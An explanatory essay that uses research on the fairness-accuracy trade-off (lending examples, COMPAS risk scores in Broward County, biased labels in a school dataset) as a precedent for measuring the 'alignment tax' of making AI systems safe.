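# The fairness–accuracy trade-off debate as a precedent for the alignment tax

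## What it means to say that fairness costs accuracy or that alignment costs capability

The fairness–accuracy trade-off is the claim that requiring a predictive model to meet a fairness condition necessarily makes its predictions less accurate. It comes from research on lending, hiring, bail and similar decisions, where a program learns from past cases to predict an outcome for a new person. The alignment tax is a looser idea from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research. It covers whatever developers lose or spend by making an AI system aligned rather than unaligned. An aligned system does what people intend and avoids harm.

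Researchers usually support both claims by scoring one model without the fairness or alignment constraint and another with it, then attributing the difference to the constraint. In fairness research, later studies traced part of that difference to flawed labels, a narrow choice of models and comparisons between unequal models. Whether the same holds for alignment depends on how researchers obtain the two scores.

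### Accuracy and two fairness criteria

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, defines accuracy as P(Ŷ = Y), the probability that the prediction Ŷ equals the target Y. Accuracy can be nearly perfect even for a useless model, such as one that predicts "no fatal accident" for every driver.

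Analysts measure a model's accuracy by setting aside some labelled past cases and counting how often the model's answers match the labels. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, call this "label alignment", a useful term because the labels are recorded judgments and can be wrong. Their example is redlining, in which US lenders denied loans to qualified Black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters, so a model that reproduces those labels is counted as accurate.

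A group fairness constraint requires some statistic to be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Two such constraints recur in the literature. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group, so a lender must accept the same share of applicants from each. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In lending, the true positive rate is the share of applicants accepted among those who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share accepted among those who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

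The two criteria behave differently in a hypothetical case where a lender has 100 applicants in group A, 60 of whom would repay, and 100 in group B, 40 of whom would repay.

| Lender's rule | Accepted, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60 / 40 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% |
| Best rule under demographic parity | 50 / 50 | 83% / 100% | 0% / 17% | 90% |
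| Ordinary model | 58 / 42 | 90% / 75% | 10% / 20% | 84% |
| Ordinary model, adjusted to equalized odds | 53 / 42 | 75% / 75% | 20% / 20% | 77.5% |

Perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity. To reach parity, the lender must turn away people in group A who would repay or accept people in group B who would default. If it approves the same number of people in each group, and that number is between 40 and 60, it makes 20 mistakes in total. Outside that range it makes more, so the highest accuracy it can reach under parity is 90%. Hardt and colleagues' main objection to demographic parity is that it rules out the ideal predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with the group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) makes the same point.

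Equalized odds always permits a perfect predictor, but lenders do not have one. The ordinary model in the table makes more errors in group B. The repair that Hardt and colleagues propose changes some of the trained model's answers without changing the model. In this example, the best repair of this kind randomly rejects about 18% of the group A applicants whom the model had accepted and accepts about 13% of those it had rejected. Group A then gets error rates as bad as group B's, nobody in group B gains anything, and accuracy falls by 6.5 points. Hardt and colleagues defend the method, despite this seemingly perverse result, because it makes the lender bear the loss from poor predictions for group B, which the lender can recover by collecting better data on that group.

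### The Pareto frontier

Fairness constraints can be more or less strict. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate need only be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The perfect predictor fails this test because it accepts 40 people from group B and 60 from group A, a ratio of two-thirds. If the lender accepts 48 people from group B, it passes, with eight mistakes and an accuracy of 96%. Accuracy is therefore 100% with a gap of 20 percentage points in acceptance rates, 96% with a gap of 12, and 90% with no gap.

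Those points lie on a Pareto frontier, the set of models for which neither of two scores can rise unless the other falls. Cooper and Abrams use the example of a company with a fixed amount of steel for cars and planes. On the frontier, making another plane means making fewer cars, while below it the company is wasting steel. A model below the frontier could become fairer with no loss of accuracy, as *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) points out in discussing what the law might demand of such models. The ordinary model in the table, at 84% with a gap of 16 points, is far below the line that perfect prediction would allow.

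The lender may have no way to reach that line. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) therefore defines the frontier over a given class of prediction functions, and a different class gives a different frontier. *FACT* (2020) computes two frontiers, one for any conceivable model and one for modifications of a specific model. On the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records for predicting income, accuracy on the first frontier started to fall only when the gap in equalized odds dropped below 0.01. Some existing fairness methods lost accuracy at larger gaps.

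Cooper and Abrams object that much of the field calls the trade-off "inherent" after a few experiments, and that drawing a trade-off curve already frames fairness and accuracy as opposed. This describes the field's habits fairly, but it does not change the arithmetic of demographic parity, where the loss of accuracy follows from the labels and the criterion alone. The objection is relevant to whether anyone should accept those labels.

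### The alignment tax

The idea behind the alignment tax began as a claim about time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compared two projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. One tries to build an aligned system and is careful enough to have better than a 25% chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, because of extra code, extra testing and the fast solutions it would have to give up. He argued from analogies such as space probes and secure software, and had nothing to measure.

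Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, discussed the idea in 2019 and 2020 under the name "alignment tax". The *alignment tax* topic page on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, credits him with two ways of dealing with it: getting companies and governments to accept the tax, and doing research that lowers it.

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) made the alignment tax something to test. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, described the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". Their simplest intervention was to place a prompt before the task, containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, so they could run the same model with and without it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as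 the first study of the alignment tax. It also traces the idea through work on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The usual term in that work is "safety tax", meaning the drop in reasoning scores after developers train such a model to refuse harmful requests.

In the winter of 2022–23, Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three kinds in his post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

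- A performance tax is a loss of ability. The unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores Z′, which is lower.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for people who rate the model's answers. For InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that the company trained to follow instructions, Leike's rough guess was 5–20% of what GPT-3 itself had cost to develop.
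- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and a sufficiently aligned one. It was about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post it was about three, since the team could reuse code and data.

Leike also proposed expressing the performance tax as extra computing. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to get back to score Z, the tax is 100%. In his other example, the model writes four answers on a tenth of all tasks. Leike puts that tax at 40%, but the extra computing is 30%, because one of the four answers would have been necessary anyway. Most published measurements concern the performance tax, though *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and complexity of implementation, on the grounds that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when both are low.

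At one extreme there is no tax. The aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the other extreme, the tax is so high that alignment is infeasible, and the choice is between an unaligned system and none. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a forum post of 7 October 2021 that the tax is 0% if safety and capability do not trade off at all, and infinite if people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. An infinite tax makes no sense as a loss of test score, since a model can lose at most its whole score. It makes sense under Leike's other measure, because no amount of extra time, money or computing would let the safe system do what the unsafe one does. Byrnes thought some trade-off was inevitable, because even safety testing takes staff and computers away from other work, and he wanted people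 to ask how large it was.

### Four choices behind one subtraction

For performance, both literatures arrive at the same formula:

cost = S(baseline) − S(constrained model)

S is the score on some target, and the baseline is the model without the fairness constraint or the safety training. *Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) defines the "price of fairness" as the share of accuracy lost compared with the best model that ignores fairness. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as a general capability score before safety training minus the score after it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning the same way, and says that this definition attributes the drop directly to safety alignment.

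That last step is too quick, because the subtraction picks up every difference between the two models and every quirk of the test. Sun and colleagues are more careful. They study one mechanism and list data curation, badly specified objectives, refusal calibration, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity as other possible contributors. Most such influences affect the result through one of four choices.

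The target is the recorded label or scoring rule that decides which answers count as right. Suppose that 60 people in the lender's group B would repay, but an earlier lender's prejudice put 20 of them on file as defaulters. A lender who accepts exactly the 60 good borrowers in each group meets demographic parity and makes no mistakes, yet scores 90%, because 20 correct decisions count as errors when checked against the file. The "perfect" predictor in the table scores 100% and turns away 20 people who would have repaid. Parity therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points measured against the file, but raises it by 10 points measured against who would actually repay. Equalized odds has the same problem, since its error rates come from the same file. Small details of the target also affect language models' scores. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Askell and colleagues found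 a small tax from their prompt, and a much larger change in score from the way they formatted the test items.

The baseline is easy to get wrong without noticing. Sun and colleagues define it as a pretrained model, but their experiments apply safety training to "Instruct" versions of the Qwen and Llama models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Their measurements therefore leave out any capability gained or lost in that earlier training. Leike notes that the tax on everyday usability is even negative when measured against a raw pretrained model, because such models are so hard to use.

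The model class is the set of models, or of permitted changes to a model, from which training may choose. The lender's 6.5-point loss from equalized odds applies to a narrow class, in which the lender could only overturn a finished model's decisions at random. The loss might be smaller with a new model and better data on group B. For a language model, the permitted changes may range from a prompt, which leaves every parameter unchanged, to training that can alter all of them.

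The training method also matters. Sun and colleagues compute gradients on small samples of general tasks such as reasoning and coding. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters most quickly reduces error on a given objective. At each step of safety training, they remove the part of the safety gradient that lies along the general-task gradients. The remaining update should improve safety while, to a first approximation, leaving general skills unchanged. With the same two-stage training otherwise, the average gain over the starting model rose from about 34% to 43% for the Qwen model and from about 20% to 33% for the Llama model. These averages combine safety and capability scores, so they show an overall improvement but not the size of the tax. Still, a tax measured under the ordinary method would have been partly due to that method. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a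 survey, likewise ties the tax to "particular training and evaluation protocols" and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that some loss is unavoidable.

The apparent cost is the part of a measured cost that disappears when researchers correct the target, the baseline, the model class or the training method, and the remaining cost is what is left. If the lender's file is correct, the 10-point cost of demographic parity relative to perfect prediction is a remaining cost, because it can be proved that no better model will reduce it. There is no such proof for the 6.5-point cost of equalized odds, which would shrink to zero as prediction for both groups approached perfection. Corrections can also raise the measured cost, since a weak baseline hides a real loss. Where there is no proof, "remaining" means only that the corrections tried so far have not removed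 the cost.

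## Pretrial risk scores and the argument that fairness must cost accuracy

Many American judges consult a risk score when they decide whether a defendant should await trial in jail or at home. One scoring program, COMPAS, rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history but not race. The news organisation ProPublica nevertheless found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black people as risky more than twice as often as white people.

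Several researchers then proposed algorithms that would equalise such rates. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved that equalising them generally reduces public safety, and used the Broward records to estimate by how much. The proof makes theirs the strongest case for the fairness–accuracy trade-off, since most work on the subject infers it from experiments.

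### Why a single threshold is best

Let p(x) be the probability that a defendant with recorded characteristics x will commit a violent crime if released. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If c is 0.35, jailing 100 people is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 35 violent crimes. A decision rule d(x) equals 1 for defendants it detains and 0 for those it releases. Its "immediate utility" is the crime it prevents minus the cost of detention:

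u(d) = E[d(x) · (p(x) − c)]

E stands for the average over all defendants. Each person the rule detains adds p(x) − c to the total, and this amount is positive if the risk is above c and negative if it is below. The total is therefore highest when the rule detains everyone with p(x) of at least c and releases everyone else. Any other rule lowers the total by the distance between p(x) and c for each person it treats differently. Accuracy is the special case c = 0.5, where a needless detention and a missed crime count equally.

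Under demographic parity, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues call statistical parity, the best rule detains the same share of each group, starting with the riskiest people. If the groups have different distributions of risk, their cut-offs will usually differ, so at least one cut-off is not c. Anyone whose risk lies between that cut-off and c gets the wrong decision. The theorem assumes that there are defendants at every level of risk, so some will always be in that range.

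The theorem also covers predictive equality, the half of equalized odds that requires equal false positive rates across groups. Here, the false positive rate is the share of people detained among those who would not have committed a violent crime. Suppose a rule jails some people with a 10% risk and releases others in the same group with a 60% risk. Releasing ten of the first kind frees nine who would not have offended, while jailing ten of the second kind detains only four such people. The rule can therefore jail more people in total without raising the false positive rate, and the net increase consists entirely of people who would have offended. The best rule again uses one cut-off per group, and the cut-offs tend to differ.

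A hypothetical county with 100 defendants in each of two groups shows the size of these losses.

| Risk of violent crime if released | Defendants in group A | Defendants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 30 |
| 40% | 10 | 10 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 70 | 50 |

If the county released everyone, it could expect 20 violent crimes from group A and 30 from group B. With c at 0.35, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is 40% or above. The next table compares that rule with the best rule under each constraint, with 60 people detained in every case.

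| Rule | Detained, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Expected crimes by released defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 20 / 40 | 12.5% / 25.7% | 18 |
| Demographic parity | 30 / 30 | 21% / 17% | 19 |
| Predictive equality | 27.6 / 32.4 | 19% / 19% | 18.8 |

To reach demographic parity, the county jails the ten people in group A with a 30% risk and frees the ten in group B with a 40% risk. This adds one expected crime. The formula gives the same answer, since the decision changes for 20 people whose risks are each 0.05 from the threshold. Predictive equality requires exchanging only about eight people from each group, whom the county would have to pick by lottery among those with equal risk.

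A conflict can arise even when two groups have equal base rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 25% risk, while half of the other group has a 10% risk and half has a 40% risk. Both groups average 25%, but a threshold of 35% detains nobody in the first group and half of the second. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have equal average risk but different spreads.

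They also argue that the single threshold is fair in another sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Under separate thresholds, a county could release a Black defendant and jail an equally risky white one. US courts would probably subject such a policy to "strict scrutiny", their most demanding test for government decisions that classify people by race.

### The estimated cost in Broward County

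The Broward sample contained 3,377 Black and white defendants. Each had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years or spent at least two years outside custody without such an arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own risk model on these records, without using race, because COMPAS scores are coarse and its makers had not fitted them to Broward. Their model ranked a person who reoffended as riskier than one who did not 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS.

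They then chose thresholds that would detain 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS scored 5 or higher. They fitted the model and thresholds on 70% of the records, measured the results on the rest, and averaged over 100 random splits. Besides demographic parity and predictive equality, they tested a conditional form of parity, which requires equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions.

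| Constraint | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are "low risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Predictive equality | 7% | 14% |
| Parity given prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" in this table means that the single threshold would have released the person, not that the person was unlikely to offend. In the hypothetical county, 10 of the 60 people detained under demographic parity (also 17%) are low risk in this sense. Their risk is 30%, compared with 40% for the people they replace. The Broward figure therefore shows how many people get a different decision, but not how much their risks differ. The estimated rise in crime is the better measure of the loss from a fairness constraint.

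The single threshold also does harm, mainly to Black defendants. It detained 40% of them and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

The figures also count against a common view of which fairness constraints do the most harm to performance. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) holds that demographic parity and similar criteria tend to reduce accuracy, while developers can often equalise error rates with little or no loss. In Broward, the loss from predictive equality was only two percentage points smaller than the loss from demographic parity.

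### What determines the size of the cost

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, asked how much worse the best classifier that meets each required level of fairness performs than the best unconstrained classifier. They derived an equivalent formula for this loss and studied how it varies with the population. They published the work in 2018 as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*.

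Requiring no more fairness than the unconstrained classifier already has does not reduce accuracy. Past that point, accuracy begins to fall. For the difference in selection rates, one of the fairness measures they analyse, each further step towards equality reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

How far fairness can increase without reducing accuracy depends on how closely group membership tracks the outcome. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that everyone in one would reoffend but nobody in the other would. Any rule that detains the same share of both groups, as demographic parity requires, is then right half the time. If the recorded characteristics carry no information about group membership, every rule based on them satisfies demographic parity, so requiring it does not reduce accuracy. Menon and Williamson stress that the trade-off comes from the problem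 and not from the technique used to solve it. A better algorithm cannot remove it while the population and the recorded characteristics stay the same.

The loss of accuracy depends on how many people's decisions a fairness constraint changes and how far their risks are from the threshold. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) summarises the result as a loss proportional to the correlation between group and outcome. This is too simple, because the two groups with equal average risk have no such correlation, yet demographic parity still reduces accuracy there.

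### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes the recorded outcome is the right target. Broward's records show arrests, and people can commit crimes without being arrested. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods can also make Black people more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same offence. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is smaller for violent crime. They cite research in which the racial mix of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports and offenders' own accounts. This is reasonable indirect evidence, but Broward has only one set of labels, so nobody can compare the arrests with a better record, as researchers later did with school grades.

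An error in the target can reverse the comparison, as it did with the lender's file. Suppose heavy policing has inflated the scores of the ten people in group B with a recorded risk of 40%, and their real risk is 25%. Demographic parity detains ten people from group A with a 30% risk instead, which prevents half a crime more than the single threshold does. Judged by the recorded risks, parity still appears to prevent one crime fewer.

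The theorem also assumes that p(x) is known, whereas a county can only estimate it from the characteristics it records. Better information changes the risks themselves and, as in the lender's case, could in principle remove the loss from requiring predictive equality, but not the loss from requiring demographic parity. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) notes that researchers have improved fairness and accuracy together by collecting more data or correcting for bias in existing data. Later tests of fairness methods found that searching a wider range of models can also help. Cooper and Abrams object that collecting more data usually means more surveillance of groups that the authorities already watch closely, a harm that accuracy scores don't measure.

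Poor estimates can even hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both racial groups, 20% of people would reoffend. The official sorts Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores the details of white defendants' records and gives them all a risk of 20%. A single threshold of 30% then jails only Black people. The scores are still calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS came close to calibration in Broward, where 60% of white defendants and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 were arrested again. The imagined case shows that calibration is not enough to establish that a single threshold treats people equally.

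Finally, the theorem assumes the county can change only who goes to jail. In practice, it could supervise risky defendants in the community, which would make a false positive less harmful, or offer services that lower the chance of reoffending. It could also detain fewer people from every group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention all these options. They also point out that a uniform c ignores differences between people, such as the greater harm of jailing someone who is the only carer for their children.

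### Objections to the framing

Besides trade-off curves, Cooper and Abrams object to the phrase "cost of fairness", which implies that fairness needs a justification and accuracy does not. One could just as well speak of the cost of accuracy, and they count Corbett-Davies and colleagues among the few who discuss both costs. More seriously, they argue that when labels reflect past discrimination, as in their redlining example, the supposed trade-off is between fairness and past unfairness, and they call such a trade-off "tautological".

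This argument works to the extent that biased records cause the measured gap in risk. It does not apply to a real difference in risk, even one caused by past injustice. In that case the labels are correct, and releasing the riskier people leads to more crime. Whether the public should accept that crime for the sake of equal treatment is a moral question that better labels would not settle.

Cooper and Abrams also criticise the choice of immediate utility. Detention may make a later arrest more likely, but the theorem has no term for this effect. A rule that ignores it could help produce the high risks that it later treats as given.

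A fairness constraint reduces the set of available models, and the best model in a smaller set cannot beat the best model in the full set. In *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the philosopher Sina Fazelpour accepts this result but argues that it shows a trade-off between two metrics, and that it takes further assumptions to treat this as a trade-off between the values they represent.

One such assumption is that the metrics track the values they are meant to measure. Fazelpour's example is a health system that used patients' medical spending to measure their need for care. Spending was an especially poor guide to the needs of Black patients, so a model that predicted it accurately served them badly. Fazelpour recommends treating a trade-off like this as a reason to inspect the prediction target before choosing a point on the Pareto frontier. The fairness metric may also be at fault. Long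 (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all. If so, the 7% rise in crime under predictive equality would bring no moral benefit.

Fazelpour also points out that people often make the final decision, using a model's output as advice. A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if its users understand it better or if it helps correct the errors they tend to make. COMPAS scores are advice to judges, while the Broward estimates assume that the algorithm's decision is final. The 9% figure therefore applies to a decision rule, and the result in court may differ.

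Long-term effects further complicate the comparison and can favour either side. Moving towards equal representation can improve the work of a team that is already somewhat diverse, so a short-term loss may lead to a lasting gain. But a lender who meets a parity target by lending to people who cannot repay may damage those borrowers' credit and widen the original gap.

### What survives the objections

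Each of these objections rejects one of the theorem's assumptions or disputes what it implies for policy, so none of them refutes the theorem itself. A critic who replaces the target with a better one gets new values of p(x), and the same proof applies to them. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend the single threshold on similar grounds. They agree that biased labels distort risk scores and that a single threshold can be wrong when indirect or long-term effects dominate. But they argue that a parity constraint generally fixes neither problem and may make it worse, and that a bad target should instead be replaced.

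The hypothetical county partly supports both sides. Once the ten inflated scores are corrected, the best rule is again a single threshold, applied to the real risks. Under that rule, the county detains 20 people from group A and 30 from group B. Demographic parity would lead to the equivalent of half a violent crime more than this rule, compared with one whole crime when measured with the uncorrected scores. Half of the measured increase was therefore an artifact of the inflated scores, and the other half remains as long as the county has no better information and no alternative to jail or release.

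## School grades with two sets of labels, where the cost came from the wrong target

A small dataset about school students gives each student two labels: another person's guess about whether the student would succeed, and the student's actual result. A group at Ghent University trained a model on the guesses, much as an employer might train one on past hiring decisions, and then scored it against both labels, a check that was impossible with Broward County's arrest records. Making the model fairer lowered its accuracy against the guesses but raised its accuracy against the results.

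### How wrong labels create a cost

As with the lender's file, wrong labels can make demographic parity appear to reduce accuracy. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 job applicants, of whom 50 are qualified, but the employer's records mark 20 of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified. A model that copies the records scores 100% against them but 90% against the applicants' actual qualifications. A model that selects the 50 qualified people in each group satisfies parity and judges every applicant correctly, but it scores only 90% against the records.

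However, the employer can also reach parity without selecting the right people.

| Model | Selected, A / B | Accuracy against the records | Accuracy against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 50 / 30 | 100% | 90% |
| Adds the 20 wrongly marked people in group B | 50 / 50 | 90% | 100% |
| Adds 20 random people whom the records reject in group B | 50 / 50 | 90% | 86% |
| Drops 20 qualified people from group A | 30 / 30 | 90% | 80% |

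The last three models all satisfy parity and are 90% accurate against the records, so the records can't be used to choose between them. The records list 70 people in group B as rejected. If the employer picks 20 of them at random, only about six will be qualified, and the model becomes less accurate than one that copies the records. Adding people from group B improves accuracy only if more than half of those added are qualified, so the model needs other information about the applicants to identify the qualified ones. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the health system that used patients' spending to measure their need for care, where rebalancing the totals can make matters worse unless the correction reaches the right patients.

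### Simulations in which the true labels are known

Real datasets rarely include the true labels, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness*. They studied label bias, in which group membership influences the recorded label, as in the employer's records. They also studied selection bias, in which the sample leaves people out in a way that creates a misleading link between group and outcome.

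Wick and colleagues generated true labels that were independent of group membership and then corrupted some of them. They trained models on the corrupted labels, varying only how strongly each enforced fairness. In a simulation of the COMPAS data, the fairer models were less accurate against the corrupted labels but more accurate against the true ones.

To enforce demographic parity, they added a penalty to the error that the model tries to minimise in training:

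penalty = η · (p̄_A − p̄_B)²

Here p̄_A and p̄_B are the average predicted probabilities of a positive label in the two groups, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The formula contains no labels, so they could also calculate the penalty on a separate, unbiased sample of people without recorded outcomes. As selection bias increased, the model that used this sample kept its accuracy, while the other fairness methods they tested did not.

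Favier and colleagues explain why label bias and selection bias behave differently. Label bias changes what the data record about people, but not which people are in the data. A model therefore has the same selection rates in the biased data as in the real population, and if the true labels satisfy parity, pushing the model towards parity can bring it closer to the truth. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so even a perfect model can appear unfair.

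Suppose the employer's labels are all correct, but 20 qualified people from group B are missing from the sample, leaving 80, of whom 30 are qualified. A perfect model selects 50% of group A but only 37.5% of group B. To select half of group B's sample, the model would have to accept ten unqualified people. In the full population, it would then accept 60 people from group B and 50 from group A, which creates a gap in the other direction. Favier and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where a method that enforces fairness during training did best against label bias but struggled with selection bias.

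*Unlocking Fairness* (2019) appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. One reviewer complained that every experiment used synthetic data and that the new method needed unlabelled data that were already fair. The conference's summary of the reviews recommended acceptance because the ideas were unusually interesting, even though the reviewers found the experiments lacking.

The argument can also look circular, because anyone who assumes the truth is fair should expect fair models to do well. Wick and colleagues reply that fairness alone does not make a model accurate, since a model that guesses at random is also fair. They are right, as the table above shows, but their reply defends only the claim that accuracy can rise. They do not claim that earlier theories of the trade-off were wrong, and they accept that enforcing fairness could reduce accuracy where groups really differ.

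### A proof that ideal data exist

The trade-off can also be misleading when the labels are correct, if the other recorded information is worse for one group. In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020) assume that the labels are right but that characteristics such as test scores separate qualified from unqualified people less clearly in the disadvantaged group. Their fairness criterion is equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of qualified people from every group.

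In the paper's example, half of each group is qualified, and the exam scores of qualified and unqualified people in each group follow separate bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4. The most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. These cut-offs reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group but 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the second cut-off to 2 makes these rejection rates equal, but it lets in more unqualified people, so accuracy in the disadvantaged group falls from 93.3% to 90.9%.

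Dutta and colleagues approximate these error rates with Chernoff information, which measures how well the best possible rule can separate two kinds of cases. They prove that whenever the data separate these cases less well in one group than in the other, using the most accurate rule for each group violates their version of equal opportunity. Changing the rules to satisfy it reduces accuracy for at least one group.

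They also prove that one can always construct "ideal" data for the disadvantaged group in which the fair rule is the most accurate one. In the exam example, the construction moves the average score of unqualified people in that group from 1 to 0. A cut-off of 2 is then the most accurate for both groups, with 97.7% accuracy in each. The same rule loses 2.4 points of accuracy on the original scores and none on the ideal ones.

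The existence of ideal data is not evidence that the original data were biased, because the proof's construction works for any data with unequal separation, whether the cause is a bad exam or a real difference between the groups. Dutta and colleagues also acknowledge that the ideal data need not be unique. For example, if unqualified people in the disadvantaged group averaged 1 and qualified people averaged 3, a cut-off of 2 would again be the best, although it would be right only 84% of the time. To choose among the candidates, they propose looking for the ideal data closest to the original. This is a sensible rule, but the closest candidate may still not describe the real population.

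Their analysis of extra information is more useful in practice because it does not depend on an imagined population. Suppose the employer gives the disadvantaged group a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. With both scores, the fair rule is right 92.7% of the time in that group instead of 90.9%, and the loss from fairness shrinks from 2.4 points to 1.6. Extra information helps only if it reveals something about who is qualified that the first score does not. Dutta and colleagues recognise that further tests can burden test-takers, but they argue that applicants for jobs or loans often welcome another chance to show their strengths.

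### The experiment with two sets of school labels

Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, offered a way to test fairness methods on people's real judgments. They took an existing dataset that recorded whether each student had succeeded in their education, and collected a second set of labels by showing participants some of a student's characteristics and asking them to predict whether that student would succeed. Lenders and Calders describe these participants as biased against men, and the actual results as the labels that students deserve. Their fuller 2023 paper, *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, explains that simulated labels are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions.

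In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used this dataset of 856 students, under the name SchoolPerformance, to benchmark fairness methods. They treated sex and parents' education as the sensitive characteristics and removed other records of a student's results, which would have revealed the answer. They then trained a small neural network on the participants' guesses, applying fairness methods at several strengths. Some methods change the training data, some change the training process, and one adjusts the finished model's decisions.

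The benchmark measures unfairness by how far any group's rate is from the overall rate. If a model predicts success for 60% of all students but only 45% of men, the violation of demographic parity is 0.25, because 45% is a quarter lower than 60%. For equal opportunity, the benchmark makes the same comparison among students who truly succeeded.

Defrance and colleagues plotted accuracy against unfairness, averaging the results over five random splits of the students into training and test sets. They found the usual trade-off when they measured accuracy against the guesses, but fairness and accuracy rose together when they used the actual results. The models and students were the same in both comparisons, so the apparent loss of accuracy came from measuring it against the guesses instead of the actual results.

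Methods with a better trade-off against the guesses did worse against the actual results, so a school that chose its method in the usual way would have tended to choose a poor one.

This can happen with the employer's records. Suppose two methods each select 50 people from each group. The first keeps everyone marked qualified in the records and adds 20 people from group B at random, so it scores 90% against the records and 86% against the truth. The second finds all 20 wrongly marked people but makes ten errors in group A, rejecting five qualified people and accepting five unqualified ones. It scores 95% against the truth but only 85% against the records, where it loses points for correcting their mistakes. The order does not always reverse. If the second method made 30 errors in group A instead of ten, it would score worse than the first against both targets. The reversal in the school data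 therefore suggests that the methods differed more in how closely they followed the guesses than in how many ordinary mistakes they made.

The experiment is small. If a fifth of the students were in the test set, one percentage point of accuracy would represent fewer than two people. Defrance and colleagues describe datasets with two sets of labels as rare and often small, and they call for more. They also ran the benchmark on US census records, which they consider free of label bias though not of other biases. There, performance generally fell as they demanded more fairness, although one method lost nothing on some measures. The school result is good evidence that a wrong target can account for all of a measured loss of accuracy, but it does not show how often this happens.

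A school that already had the actual results could train its model on them, as Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend when the target is bad. Fairness methods helped in the experiment because the models could learn only from the guesses. Many employers and lenders are in a similar position because they never find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

### Knowing which way the labels are wrong

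The employer's records show 50 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. The records could be correct, or they could be biased and both groups could have 50. Parity can raise accuracy from 90% to 100% if the records are biased, but lowers it from 100% to 90% if they are correct. The records alone cannot show which is true. The school experiment could settle the question because the students' results did not depend on the guesses. Such a check is easier in some fields than in others. An expert can correct a faulty answer in a test for language models, but nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

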